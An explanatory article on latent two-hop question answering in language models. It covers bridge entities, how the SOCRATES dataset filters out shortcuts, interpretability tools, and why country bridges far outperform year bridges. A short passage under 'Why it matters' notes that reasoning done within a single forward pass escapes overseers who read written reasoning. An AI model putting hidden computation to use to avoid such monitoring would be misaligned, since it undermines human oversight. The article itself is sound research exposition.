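# Bridge entity type and relation type in latent two-hop question answering

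## What is a latent two-hop answer, and what is a bridge entity?

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something that the question describes but does not name. For example, answering "What is the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located?" requires two facts: the university is in Cambodia, and Cambodia's anthem is "Nokor Reach". Large language models often learn both facts in training. Since about 2023, researchers have closely studied whether models can combine such facts without first writing the intermediate answer, here "Cambodia".

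*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) sets out the common notation for two-hop questions, using examples like the one above. The question names the head entity, e1. A first relation, r1, leads from e1 to the bridge entity, e2, which the question does not name. A second relation, r2, leads from e2 to the answer entity, e3. If each relation is a function, the two single-hop facts are r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the two-hop question asks for r2(r1(e1)). The bridge's descriptive mention is the phrase that stands in for it, such as "the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics stands".

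Besides the university question, another question is about a person, the Filipino musician Ryan Cayabyab, who was born the year Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

| | Through a country | Through a year |
|---|---|---|
| Head entity (e1) | Royal University of Law and Economics | Ryan Cayabyab |
| First relation (r1) | country of location | year of birth |
| Bridge entity (e2) | Cambodia | 1954 |
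| Second relation (r2) | national anthem | Nobel laureate in Chemistry |
| Answer entity (e3) | "Nokor Reach" | Linus Pauling |

A year is an unusual entity, but it plays the same part in the chain as the country. Each pair of relations is a composition type. One column shows university–location country–anthem, and the other shows person–birth year–Nobel laureate.

### Answering with and without writing the bridge

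A model answers latently when it produces e3 without first writing out e2. With chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate reasoning ("Cayabyab's birth year is 1954, and in 1954...") before the answer. Chat models tend to do this unprompted, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues had to suppress it. They posed each question as a sentence ending in a blank, told the model to write only what goes in the blank, and discarded any answer that mentioned e2 before e3. For comparison, they gave the models the same sentences and asked for a step-by-step explanation first.

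When OpenAI's GPT-4o knew both single facts behind a question, it answered correctly 92.8% of the time with chain of thought and 7.6% of the time latently. The 7.6% doesn't apply to two-hop questions in general, because the bridge entity in most of the test questions is a year, and those questions turn out to be hard to answer latently. Still, models got almost no questions right latently but wrong with chain of thought.

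Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 6.1% even when instructed to work out the birth year internally and use it. When the same model failed with chain of thought, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96.0% of cases. Yang, Kassner and colleagues conjecture from this that writing the bridge entity down is the main reason chain of thought helps. The evidence is consistent with this, though it comes from 2024 models.

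In these experiments, a model "knows" a fact if it completes the single-fact sentence correctly. Knowing both facts does not guarantee a correct two-hop answer. Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, completed both questions in the table correctly. It also correctly gave 1946 as the founding year of Nyenrode Business University and Hermann Hesse as the 1946 literature laureate, but it incorrectly gave Albert Camus as the laureate in Nyenrode's founding year.

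Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, collected between 202 and 595 failures of this sort from each of six models. A typical question is "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". The model can name John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, but still gets the combined question wrong. An ordinary program would look up the performer in a table, then look up that person's spouse in the same table. Because of how its network runs, a language model has no table that it can consult twice.

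### How a network recalls a single fact

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

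x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between tokens, from earlier ones to later ones. The MLP works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

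A language model produces one token per forward pass through its layers. With chain of thought, it runs another pass for each token it writes, with all the earlier tokens as input. In a latent answer, the model must compute the first token of the answer in a single pass.

The usual account of how a model retrieves a single fact comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple".

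Geva and colleagues found that attributes of the subject gather at the subject's last token in the early layers. In GPT-J, the hidden state at the end of "Joe Montana" encoded words such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", regardless of what followed in the prompt. Most of this information comes from the early MLPs. Switching off ten of them in a row in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

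Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention at that token then uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's token. The researchers found this order by blocking attention from the last token for a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject words lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect came in later layers. Extraction also involves selecting the right attribute from many candidates, since before this step it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state's ranking of tokens.

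The account leaves about a third of GPT-2's answers unexplained, since attention visibly delivered the answer in 68.2% of prompts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes another route. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, read mostly the relation and promote many answers that fit it, almost regardless of the subject. In a prompt about a capital city, such heads would favour capitals in general. Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that this independence from the subject is weaker in larger models. Camus for 1946 looks like this sort of error, a literature laureate from the wrong year, although one wrong answer can't show which heads caused it. The route can also produce right answers by luck, which is one of the shortcuts that a fair test has to remove.

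A two-hop question does not name the subject of the second fact. The anthem question does not contain the word "Cambodia", so the model has no token position where it can gather Cambodia's attributes until it works out from the description that Cambodia is meant. Biran and colleagues therefore stress that the network must resolve the first fact before the signal reaches the layers that look up the second.

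### Reading the bridge out of a hidden state

A latent answer never shows its bridge, so researchers look for the bridge in the hidden states, mostly with two tools.

The older tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion, softmax(W·h), to the hidden state h of an earlier layer, where W is the matrix that the model uses for its final output. This gives a ranking of words at every layer. When GPT-2 was given the start of a sentence ending in "an aut", the lens at first favoured "autoreceptor", then the correct "autoregressive" in later layers. The method works because each layer only adds to the vector, which tends to keep all the layers in roughly the same coordinates. It can show only what already looks like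 a prediction of the next token, and the vector may hold other information, as the post notes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, features may be represented differently from layer to layer.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the logit lens to score how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read off the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", the bridge entity. Then they replaced the song with "Thriller" and checked whether the score fell. Over 45,595 prompts and three sizes of LLaMA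 2, the correct description gave the higher score in about 70% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Artificially raising the score brought the model's answer closer to its answer for "the mother of Stevie Wonder" in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. So something like a two-step path exists, but on average the evidence for the second step is modest. The results also varied widely by composition type, and in up to 23% of the types the path appeared in more than 80% of cases.

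*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the newer tool, which has the model describe its own hidden state in words. The researcher runs the two-hop question and copies the hidden state of one token at one layer, such as the last token of the phrase that describes Cambodia. The researcher then gives the model an unrelated prompt, a list of names each followed by a short description, which ends in a placeholder "x". At some layer, the researcher replaces the hidden state of "x" with the copied one and lets the model continue the text. If it writes that Cambodia is a country in Southeast Asia, the copied state encoded Cambodia. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the first layers of Vicuna 13B, copying the hidden state of the last token. The states from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a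 country in the United Kingdom, the state from layer 4 a description of a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and the state from layer 6 a description of Diana herself, with her dates.

With Patchscopes, the layers after the insertion can add knowledge from the model's memory, so some details in the generated text may not come from the copied vector. They cannot draw anything further from the original question, because the second prompt does not contain it. Extracting a bridge is therefore decent evidence that the model had identified it, but a failed extraction may only mean that the bridge was encoded too weakly to decode, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues treat their extraction rate as a lower bound. The logit lens is in effect a special case of Patchscopes in which the copied state is inserted directly at the final layer, with no layers left to interpret it. Biran and colleagues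 therefore preferred Patchscopes, which found bridges in early layers where the logit lens did not yet rank them near the top.

The same copying can also correct an answer. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the description of the company through the model by itself, took the hidden state at its end, and inserted it after "The current CEO of". On 46 questions whose single facts Vicuna 13B knew, this gave the right answer in 50% of cases, against 19.57% for the unaided model. The 50% is generous because a question counted as correct if any pairing of layers worked. Chain of thought reached 35.71%, but it was limited to 20 tokens, so the comparison is not fair. Even so, in a good part of the failures the network contained the information it needed but did not move it to the right position.

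### Why it matters

One practical reason to study latent two-hop answers is that they affect how stored facts can be edited. Suppose Cambodia changed its anthem and an engineer corrected that one fact inside a model. If the model combines facts to name the anthem of the country where a university is located, the correction fixes its answers for every Cambodian university. If it has stored the combined answers separately, they stay wrong, and Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues point out that editing the base facts would then never be enough. Another reason is computation, since each token of written reasoning requires another pass through the network.

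Latent reasoning also matters for safety. People who oversee AI systems would like to learn what a model computed by reading its written reasoning. The more steps a model can chain in a single forward pass, the less it has to write down, and Yang, Kassner and colleagues note that such hidden steps are hard to monitor.

How well models do this depends on the type of bridge entity, which complicates all three concerns. The best models of 2024 answered more than 80% of questions latently when the bridge was a country but only about 6% when it was a year, even though they knew both single facts each time. Most of that gap closed when they could write the bridge down. Why does the same model chain facts through one kind of bridge but not another?

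## How are shortcuts kept out of two-hop questions?

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that the model used the bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But a model could get this right without working out the year, because Johansson is American and her name appears near the country's name in many documents. The United States has also hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess for any question of this form.

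The team released a first version of its paper in November 2024 and published it in *Findings of ACL*, a peer-reviewed series in computational linguistics, in July 2025. The paper introduces SOCRATES, a dataset of two-hop questions designed to block both of these shortcuts.

### Two kinds of shortcut

A model takes a subject-object shortcut when it answers from an association between the head entity and the answer entity, which it learned because the two appeared together in training text. For example, it may go straight from Johansson to the United States. It takes a relation-object shortcut when it gives the most common answer for the wording of the relation, whatever the subject, such as answering "the United States" to every question about Olympic hosts.

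Both ideas come from earlier work on single facts. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) had models fill the gap in sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ...". A model that relies only on the subject outputs the place that appears most often with Obama's name, which in the training data was Chicago, although Obama was born in Honolulu. A model that relies only on the phrase "was born in" outputs the place that appears most often with that phrase. Elazar and colleagues also tested a third heuristic, exact match, in which the model repeats the object of a sentence it memorised.

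Counting how often names appear together shows only a correlation. The clean experiment would be to retrain the model on text with altered counts and see whether its answers change, but this is impractical for large models. Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect from existing data, using a standard formula from causal inference called the backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

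For the subject-object shortcut, X records which object appears most often with the subject, Y records whether the model outputs that object, and Z is the number of times that subject and object appear together. The formula compares cases with the same Z and then averages over the values of Z, so that frequency does not distort the comparison. The team found significant effects of these heuristics in the 32 models it examined. The estimate is reliable only if the researchers' own causal diagram is correct. The models are also an older kind that fills in a masked word instead of continuing a text.

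Relying on such associations can be reasonable. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that never saw Enrico Fermi's birthplace in training and guesses Rome because the name sounds Italian. In a test of two-hop reasoning, though, even a sensible guess spoils the measurement, because it gives a right answer without chaining facts.

The head entity of a two-hop question (the first subject) and the answer entity (the last object) need not be directly related, but they can still appear in the same documents. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) took 3,000 chains of two, three or four Wikidata facts and counted how often the first subject and the last object appeared together in Wikipedia and in Dolma, an open corpus of training text from the Allen Institute for AI. Some chains were very exposed to shortcuts, but others were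 not. For example, a chain that begins with Jerry Rivers and ends with Donald Trump is fairly safe because the two names rarely appear together.

### An audit of an older question set

Many researchers had tested latent reasoning on questions not screened in this way. One example is the Compositional Celebrities dataset, which mostly asks for an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as its capital. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), a study of the internal steps behind two-hop answers, used 6,547 prompts from it, covering 14 question types and 117 bridge countries.

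Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched Dolma for the head and answer of each Compositional Celebrities question. For 85.3% of the questions, the two appeared together in the corpus. The share ranged from 20.5% to 100% depending on the composition type. Celebrities make poor head entities for shortcut-free questions because so many documents mention them alongside so many other things.

The 85.3% measures exposure, and models may not have used a shortcut on all of those questions, because a single shared document among billions may not leave a usable association. But an evaluator who sees only the right answer can't tell whether the model reached it through the bridge, and in the worst-affected types this doubt applies to every question.

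### Building SOCRATES

SOCRATES is built from Wikidata, a free public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. Yang, Kassner and colleagues joined pairs of facts that share a bridge entity, such as Cayabyab's birth year and the 1954 laureate in Chemistry. Biran and colleagues had built their 82,020 two-hop questions the same way, but they chose the entities with the most Wikidata statements as bridges. This favours well-known entities, which tend to appear in the same documents as the entities they are linked to. Yang, Kassner and colleagues needed chains of true facts whose first and last entities almost never appear together.

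They therefore chose relations carefully and applied relation-specific exclusions. Some pairs of relations almost inherently connect the head to the answer. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country where a politician was born. Many politicians work in that capital, so news reports often mention the two together for reasons unrelated to birthplace.

They also removed questions whose bridge a model could guess from the head's name. For example, the University of Cambodia's name reveals its country, so a model could answer "Nokor Reach" by recalling only the country's anthem. The Royal University of Law and Economics is a better head entity, because a model has to know where it is. Personal names cause the same problem to a lesser degree, as the guess about Fermi shows.

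For the last and strictest filter, Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and removed every question whose head and answer appeared together in any of them, however rare or irrelevant the document. This removed the Johansson question but kept the one linking Cayabyab to Pauling, because no document in the collection mentions both.

The filter also removes exact matches, because any web page stating that Pauling won his prize in the year Cayabyab was born would contain both names. As far as the corpora show, nobody had written down the complete answer to any surviving question for a model to memorise.

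### Scoring a model

Filtering the corpora addresses what a model may have read, but it can't show what a particular model knows or how it guesses, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues also check each model separately.

The first check is whether the model knows both single-hop facts. A model that gets Cayabyab's birth year wrong would fail the two-hop question even if it could combine facts, so the question is excluded for that model, though it may be kept for another.

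The second check detects guessing with ablated prompts, which are versions of the question with a part missing. Yang, Kassner and colleagues adapted the idea from Biran and colleagues, who used two such prompts. For the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", one prompt omits the head entity ("The spouse of the performer is") and the other omits the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If a model answers "Yoko Ono" to the first, it is probably guessing a popular answer. If it answers "Yoko Ono" to the second, it probably associates the song with her directly. Either way, the question can't be used to test that model. Biran and colleagues' procedure removed about 10% of their 82,020 questions for Pythia 12B, an open model from EleutherAI, and about 14% for LLaMA 3 70B.

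Checks with ablated prompts can miss shortcuts and can also discard valid questions. A model might fail on "The spouse of Imagine is" because the phrase is odd, yet still use the association between the song and Ono when it reads the full question. It might also interpret the phrase as a reference to Lennon and name his wife, in which case the check discards a question that the model can solve through the bridge. Searching the corpora for shared documents guards against the first error. The procedure doesn't correct the second, but that error only reduces the number of questions.

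The third check removes answers in which the model writes out the bridge entity before the final answer, such as "1954, so Linus Pauling", because these are neither latent successes nor latent failures.

What remains gives the measure that they call latent composability. Let K be the set of questions for which the model knows both single-hop facts, G the set of questions that it can guess from an ablated prompt, and U the set that is unusable because the model wrote the bridge before the answer. Let C be the set of two-hop questions that the model answers correctly without chain of thought. Then

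latent composability = |C ∩ (K \ (G ∪ U))| / |K \ (G ∪ U)|

where the backslash means "without" and the vertical bars count the questions in a set.

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and knows both facts behind 60 of them. It guesses 6 of the 60 from an ablated prompt and writes out the bridge in 4 others. If it answers 10 of the remaining 50 correctly, its latent composability is 20%. The 40 questions with an unknown fact and the 10 that the checks removed don't count against it.

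This makes the score fair to each model but awkward for comparing two of them, because each has its own denominator. Suppose model A knows the facts behind 50 easy questions and answers 25 of them, for a score of 50%. Model B knows the facts behind the same 50 and answers 30. It also knows the facts behind 50 harder questions and answers 10 of those. Its score is 40 out of 100, or 40%, which is lower than A's even though B leads by 60% to 50% on the 50 questions they share. To allow for these differences in what each model knows, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a comparative version of latent composability to rank models.

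### What the filters leave

SOCRATES contains 7,232 questions in 17 composition types, and their bridge entities are of four kinds.

| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of the dataset | Weight of one question in its group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 0.01 percentage points |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 0.6 percentage points |
| University | 58 | 0.8% | 1.7 percentage points |
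| City | 33 | 0.5% | 3.0 percentage points |
| All | 7,232 | 100% | |

The weights are calculated as if a model knew every fact and the checks removed no questions. In practice some questions drop out, so each one left in the small groups weighs more.

The imbalance comes from the search for shared documents, which removes a question if even one document mentions both entities. A university and its country's anthem belong to the same place, so a travel guide, a report on a graduation ceremony or a long page about Cambodia may easily mention both. The same is true of people and the cities or universities they are associated with. These bridges are real places and institutions, and the things connected to them tend to appear in the same documents.

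Shortcuts are less likely when the bridge entity is a year than when it is a country. The Filipino musician Ryan Cayabyab was born in 1954, the year the American chemist Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Writers ordinarily have no reason to discuss the two together. Years also generate many questions, because thousands of people in Wikidata share each birth year and any of them can be combined with any event of that year. Countries yield fewer, because there are only about 200 and each has one anthem.

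Scores are therefore much more reliable for some of the four groups than for others. A score of 80% on the 166 country questions would have a sampling error of about 6 points either way, compared with about 17 points for a score of 50% on the 33 city questions. An average over the whole dataset mostly measures performance on year questions, so the groups should be interpreted separately.

The filter also leaves only country questions whose heads never share a document with the answer, and these heads are most likely obscure. Answering such questions is harder than answering about a famous person, so a model that fails on them might do better on heads that appear more often in its training data. The check that both facts are known reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a model can complete a single-fact sentence correctly and still recall that fact less reliably than others.

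### Where the filters can fail

The developers of GPT-4o and Claude do not publish their training data, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues had to search public corpora instead. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.74 between co-occurrence rates in Wikipedia and in Dolma for the 3,000 chains it counted. Pairs that are common in one corpus therefore tend to be common in the other, but a pair missing from the public corpora could still appear in a private one. Partly for this reason, Yang, Kassner and colleagues added a check against Google Search.

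The stand-in also becomes weaker over time because SOCRATES itself is public on GitHub and Hugging Face, with both questions and answers. A model trained on web pages collected after November 2024 may have seen Cayabyab and Pauling together in the dataset, which was meant to use pairs that don't appear together in training data. This risk doesn't affect results for models from before that date.

The search also matches strings of characters, so it can miss a page that gives the anthem's title in Khmer script or uses only a surname. These misses let shortcuts through. The search also wrongly disqualifies a good question when it finds a document about another person or place with the same name, but this only shrinks the dataset.

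Finally, the search looks for two names anywhere in the same document, which is a crude measure of whether a model could have linked them. This makes the filter too strict for documents like Wikipedia's page on a given year, which lists notable births and also that year's Nobel laureates. Anyone famous enough for the list shares a document with the laureates, though the two names may be thousands of words apart and a model may never process them together. The filter is also too lenient about associations that build up across documents. A model could learn from thousands of pages that Khmer names go with Cambodian things in general, without any single page containing both the person in the question and the answer. Removing guessable names and running ablated prompts reduces this risk, but neither was designed to measure it.

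Researchers who control the training data can avoid most of these problems. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), which reports experiments with a fully known training set, keeps all the questions and calculates how many each of the same two shortcuts alone could get right. For the subject-object shortcut, it counts the two-hop questions whose head and answer also occur together in a single-hop fact, through any relation. That was true of 528 of 6,133 questions (8.6%) in one test set and 5,666 of 64,811 (8.7%) in another. Head and answer pairs from the two-hop training questions accounted for under 5%. A second baseline uses only the second relation, which determines whether the answer should be a person, a location or an occupation.

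Even 8.6% overestimates how often the shortcut would succeed, because a head may occur with several entities and the association alone does not pick out the right one. A model that scores far above the baselines must be using more than these associations. However, the method can't show whether any individual answer came from a shortcut, and it can't be used on commercial models, because outsiders can't count co-occurrences in their training data.

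## How far does success differ between countries, years and other bridges?

Yang, Kassner and colleagues ran SOCRATES on 41 models available in 2024. The table gives results for two of the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

| Latent composability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country bridges | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year bridges | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 12 times as high when the bridge entity was a country as when it was a year, and GPT-4o about 15 times as high. The paper's abstract rounds the best models' scores to 80% for countries and 5% for years. The two models had similar scores on both bridge types, and their 1.9-point difference on countries is well within sampling error.

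The city and university subsets are too small to show whether those bridges behave more like countries or more like years.

### What happens when the model writes the bridge

GPT-4o scored 92.8% with chain of thought, with little variation by bridge type. When it answered latently, its score was therefore roughly 8 points lower on country questions and 87 points lower on year questions.

This rules out the simple explanation that the facts behind the year questions are harder, since GPT-4o should then also have done worse on those questions when it could reason in writing. Once it has written that Ryan Cayabyab was born in 1954, it can usually name the laureate of 1954, but it has trouble recalling both facts in a single pass.

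Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% overall when instructed to work out the birth year internally, and the instruction didn't help with years either. Even if the model had failed every country question, it would have answered only about 6.2% of the year questions, still below its usual 6.7%. A different prompt might do better.

### Why the overall scores are so low

The two models' country scores suggest that they combined facts well, but their overall scores were very low. An overall score is a weighted average, and year questions carry nearly all the weight.

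Let p be the share of country questions among those that count towards a model's score. Leaving out cities and universities,

overall score = p · (country score) + (1 − p) · (year score)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this gives 8.4 = 82.6p + 6.7(1 − p), so p = 1.7 / 75.9, or about 2.2%. The same calculation gives 2.4% for GPT-4o. Both are close to the 2.3% of SOCRATES questions that have a country bridge, so the published scores are consistent with each other. This also suggests that the checks on each model removed country and year questions at similar rates. The true values of p could be somewhat lower if the models did well on city and university questions, which make up another 1.3% of the set.

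These few country questions account for about 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers and 27% of GPT-4o's. The next table shows what both models would score on sets with more country questions if their success rates on each question type stayed the same.

| Share of country questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% (SOCRATES) | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 25% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
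| 50% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 76.6% |

With an even mix of countries and years, both models would score about 45%, more than five times their actual overall scores. The mix can also change which model ranks higher, although the difference between them is too small to matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the higher overall score on SOCRATES because it did slightly better on years, but GPT-4o would overtake it on any set with more than about 34% country questions.

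The mix of questions in SOCRATES reflects which ones passed the filter on shared documents, not how often people ask about countries or years. An average over the dataset therefore reflects the question set as much as the model.

### Larger models

Averages also make the effect of model size hard to see. In the first version of *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues reported that larger models tended to have higher latent composability, but that the gain differed significantly by bridge type.

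If the best models answered only 5% to 7% of year questions, a small model that answered none was at most about 7 points behind, while on country questions a small model could be more than 80 points behind. But if a model doubled its country score from 40% to 80% and stayed the same on years, its SOCRATES average would rise by less than 1 point.

Latent composability also rose roughly in line with the number of single-hop facts that a model knew, and here too the rate depended on the type of bridge. The measure already leaves out questions with an unknown fact, so models that knew more facts were also better at combining the ones they knew. Model size could explain both, since larger models tend to store more facts and have more capacity to process them. More frequent exposure to the facts in training is another possible explanation.

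### Scores on a set with shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues also tested models on a shortcut-prone version of the data, and the scores were about three times as high. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, cites a drop of nearly this size as a sign that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory.

That conclusion is too broad, at least for the best models on questions with country bridges. These models still answered more than 80% of those questions after the filters removed every known shortcut. The conclusion fits the year questions better, since the models had little ability left on those after filtering.

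A threefold difference between two averages may also partly reflect the mix of questions. Tripling Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.4% gives about 25%, and the table above shows that a set with a quarter country questions would produce this score without any shortcuts. A filter that removes mostly country questions can lower an average both by blocking shortcuts and by leaving a harder mix. The threefold ratio measures shortcuts alone only if both sets have about the same proportions of bridge types. Comparing the sets one bridge type at a time would avoid this problem.

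### Could the gap be an artefact?

Even if these numbers are correct, they may not show that models combine facts better through countries. The country questions may have been easier to answer through leftover shortcuts. Such shortcuts could raise the country scores, but they can't explain why the year scores are so low.

To explain the whole gap between countries and years, a leak that the filters missed would have to affect at least four out of five country questions. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet combines facts no better through countries than through years, and so would solve only 6.7% of country questions without a leak. If a leak gives it the right answer to a share x of these questions, its 82.6% accuracy means that 82.6 = 100x + 6.7(1 − x), so x is about 81%. The same calculation gives about 84% for GPT-4o.

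The first candidate is private training documents that mention both a university and its country's anthem. Yang, Kassner and colleagues added their Google Search check partly to catch these. With the check, latent composability fell by an average of 3% in relative terms across the five models they compared, so a score of 80% would fall to between 77% and 78%.

The average may understate the effect on country questions, which are the most likely to share a web page with their answers. If the 0.03 refers to overall scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from 8.4% to about 8.1%. Even if the entire loss came from country questions and their share of the set stayed the same, the model's country score would still be about 71%, more than ten times its year score. The check isn't conclusive, because a Google search can't find everything in a private training set, such as licensed books. But to explain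 the country score, such documents would have to cover most of the country questions, even though the web search found hardly any trace of them.

A second objection is that the model may guess a country from a name or a language. The filters removed heads whose names reveal the bridge, but subtler clues remain, such as a surname that sounds Khmer or a university name in Portuguese. By contrast, a person's name reveals almost nothing about their exact birth year.

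This makes the first step easier for countries, but a model that guesses Cambodia from a Khmer surname, rather than recalling the person's country, still has to get from Cambodia to "Nokor Reach" without writing "Cambodia" down. A clue could bypass the bridge only if it led straight from the name to the anthem, and the ablated prompts should catch many of these cases. Clues would also have to be precise to produce scores above 80%. A Portuguese name fits Portugal, Brazil, Angola and Mozambique, among others, and each has its own anthem.

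The part of this objection that still holds is more about why the gap exists than whether it exists. Countries may have an advantage partly because a model can identify the bridge in more than one way. It can recall where a university is, and the university's name may confirm the location, but for a birth year it has only the recalled fact.

The third objection is that the country subset is small, with at most 166 questions, but chance alone can't produce a gap this large between countries and years. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall the facts behind all 166, it would have answered about 137 correctly at its success rate for countries, compared with about 11 at its rate for years. With just 40 usable questions, the numbers would be about 33 and 3.

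These calculations treat the questions as independent, which they aren't. Two questions about different Cambodian universities have the same bridge and answer, so a model that knows the anthem well will tend to get both right. If the 166 questions were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the sampling error on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score would be about 17 points either way, and the lower end of the range would be about 66%.

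The 17 composition types in SOCRATES cover only a small part of what one could ask, and only some of them go through a country. Good results on those country types don't show that models can chain any two facts through a country. The country and year questions also involve different relations, so bridge type is not the only difference between the two groups.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published SOCRATES scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. The gap of more than 75 points therefore comes from models that are now about two years old. Results from a test today would be harder to interpret because SOCRATES is now public.

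The closest recent evidence comes from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. It reports results on Wikidata questions for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Nvidia (Nemotron). The questions use 30 single-answer relations, such as director, founder, father and birth year, with 200 chains of facts for each length from one to six. As in SOCRATES, a chain counted for a model only if the model correctly answered a separate question about each fact.

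The three groups of models answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions from memory. The question sets differ too much to tell whether this is an advance on the 8.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With its 2024 success rates on countries and years, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 37% on a mix of the two with 40% country questions, and 64% on a mix with about 75%. Detkov and colleagues also did not break down their results by bridge type. One of their examples, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", has a person as its bridge, a type that SOCRATES lacks.

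Their protection against shortcuts is also weaker. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two of its non-adjacent entities, or if an entity's name appeared inside the name of an earlier one. They did not check whether the first and last entities appeared together in any text. The *Jaws* question passes their test, since Wikidata links the film to Steven Spielberg and Spielberg to 1946, but not the film to 1946. The SOCRATES filter would have rejected it, because any short biography of Spielberg mentions both *Jaws* and 1946. The 37–64% may therefore include some answers that models reached through such associations.

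Detkov and colleagues found a sharp contrast between facts in memory and facts in the prompt, which agrees with the chain-of-thought results. When they wrote the needed facts into the prompt, with an invented name for each entity and 16 decoy chains mixed in, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly. In a separate test on random networks of 50 to 60 points, the models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point. They could name a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time, although the prompt listed every connection. So even with all the facts in the prompt, success on two-step questions depended heavily on the material.

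Newer models also seem to do better when the bridge is a number. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports success rates of 46–60% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a different set of two-hop questions. Neither set allows a comparison of countries and years in the same newer model, so it is unclear whether the 2024 gap has narrowed.

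## Does the bridge entity's type matter, or the relations around it?

The country and year questions in SOCRATES differ in their relations as well as their bridge entities. A typical country question asks for the anthem of the country where a university is located, while a typical year question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a person was born. The gap of more than 75 points could come from the bridge entity, either relation, or some mixture.

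| | Country bridge (166 questions) | Year bridge (6,975 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| First relation (r1) | location of a university: 138 | year of birth: 6,257 |
| | country of birth: 28 | founding year of a university: 716 |
| | | year of an event: 2 |
| Second relation (r2) | anthem: 123 | winner of a prize or tournament: 5,118 |
| | ISO code: 36 | city of an event: 1,451 |
| | founding year: 7 | leader of a host country: 269 |
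| | | country of an event: 137 |

The ISO code is a three-digit number an international standard assigns to each country. The winners are Nobel laureates and champions of the Masters golf tournament, and the events include the Olympics, the G7 summit and the Eurovision Song Contest.

No relation has the same role in both columns, so a model that handles anthems well and laureates badly would get the same scores as one that handles countries well and years badly.

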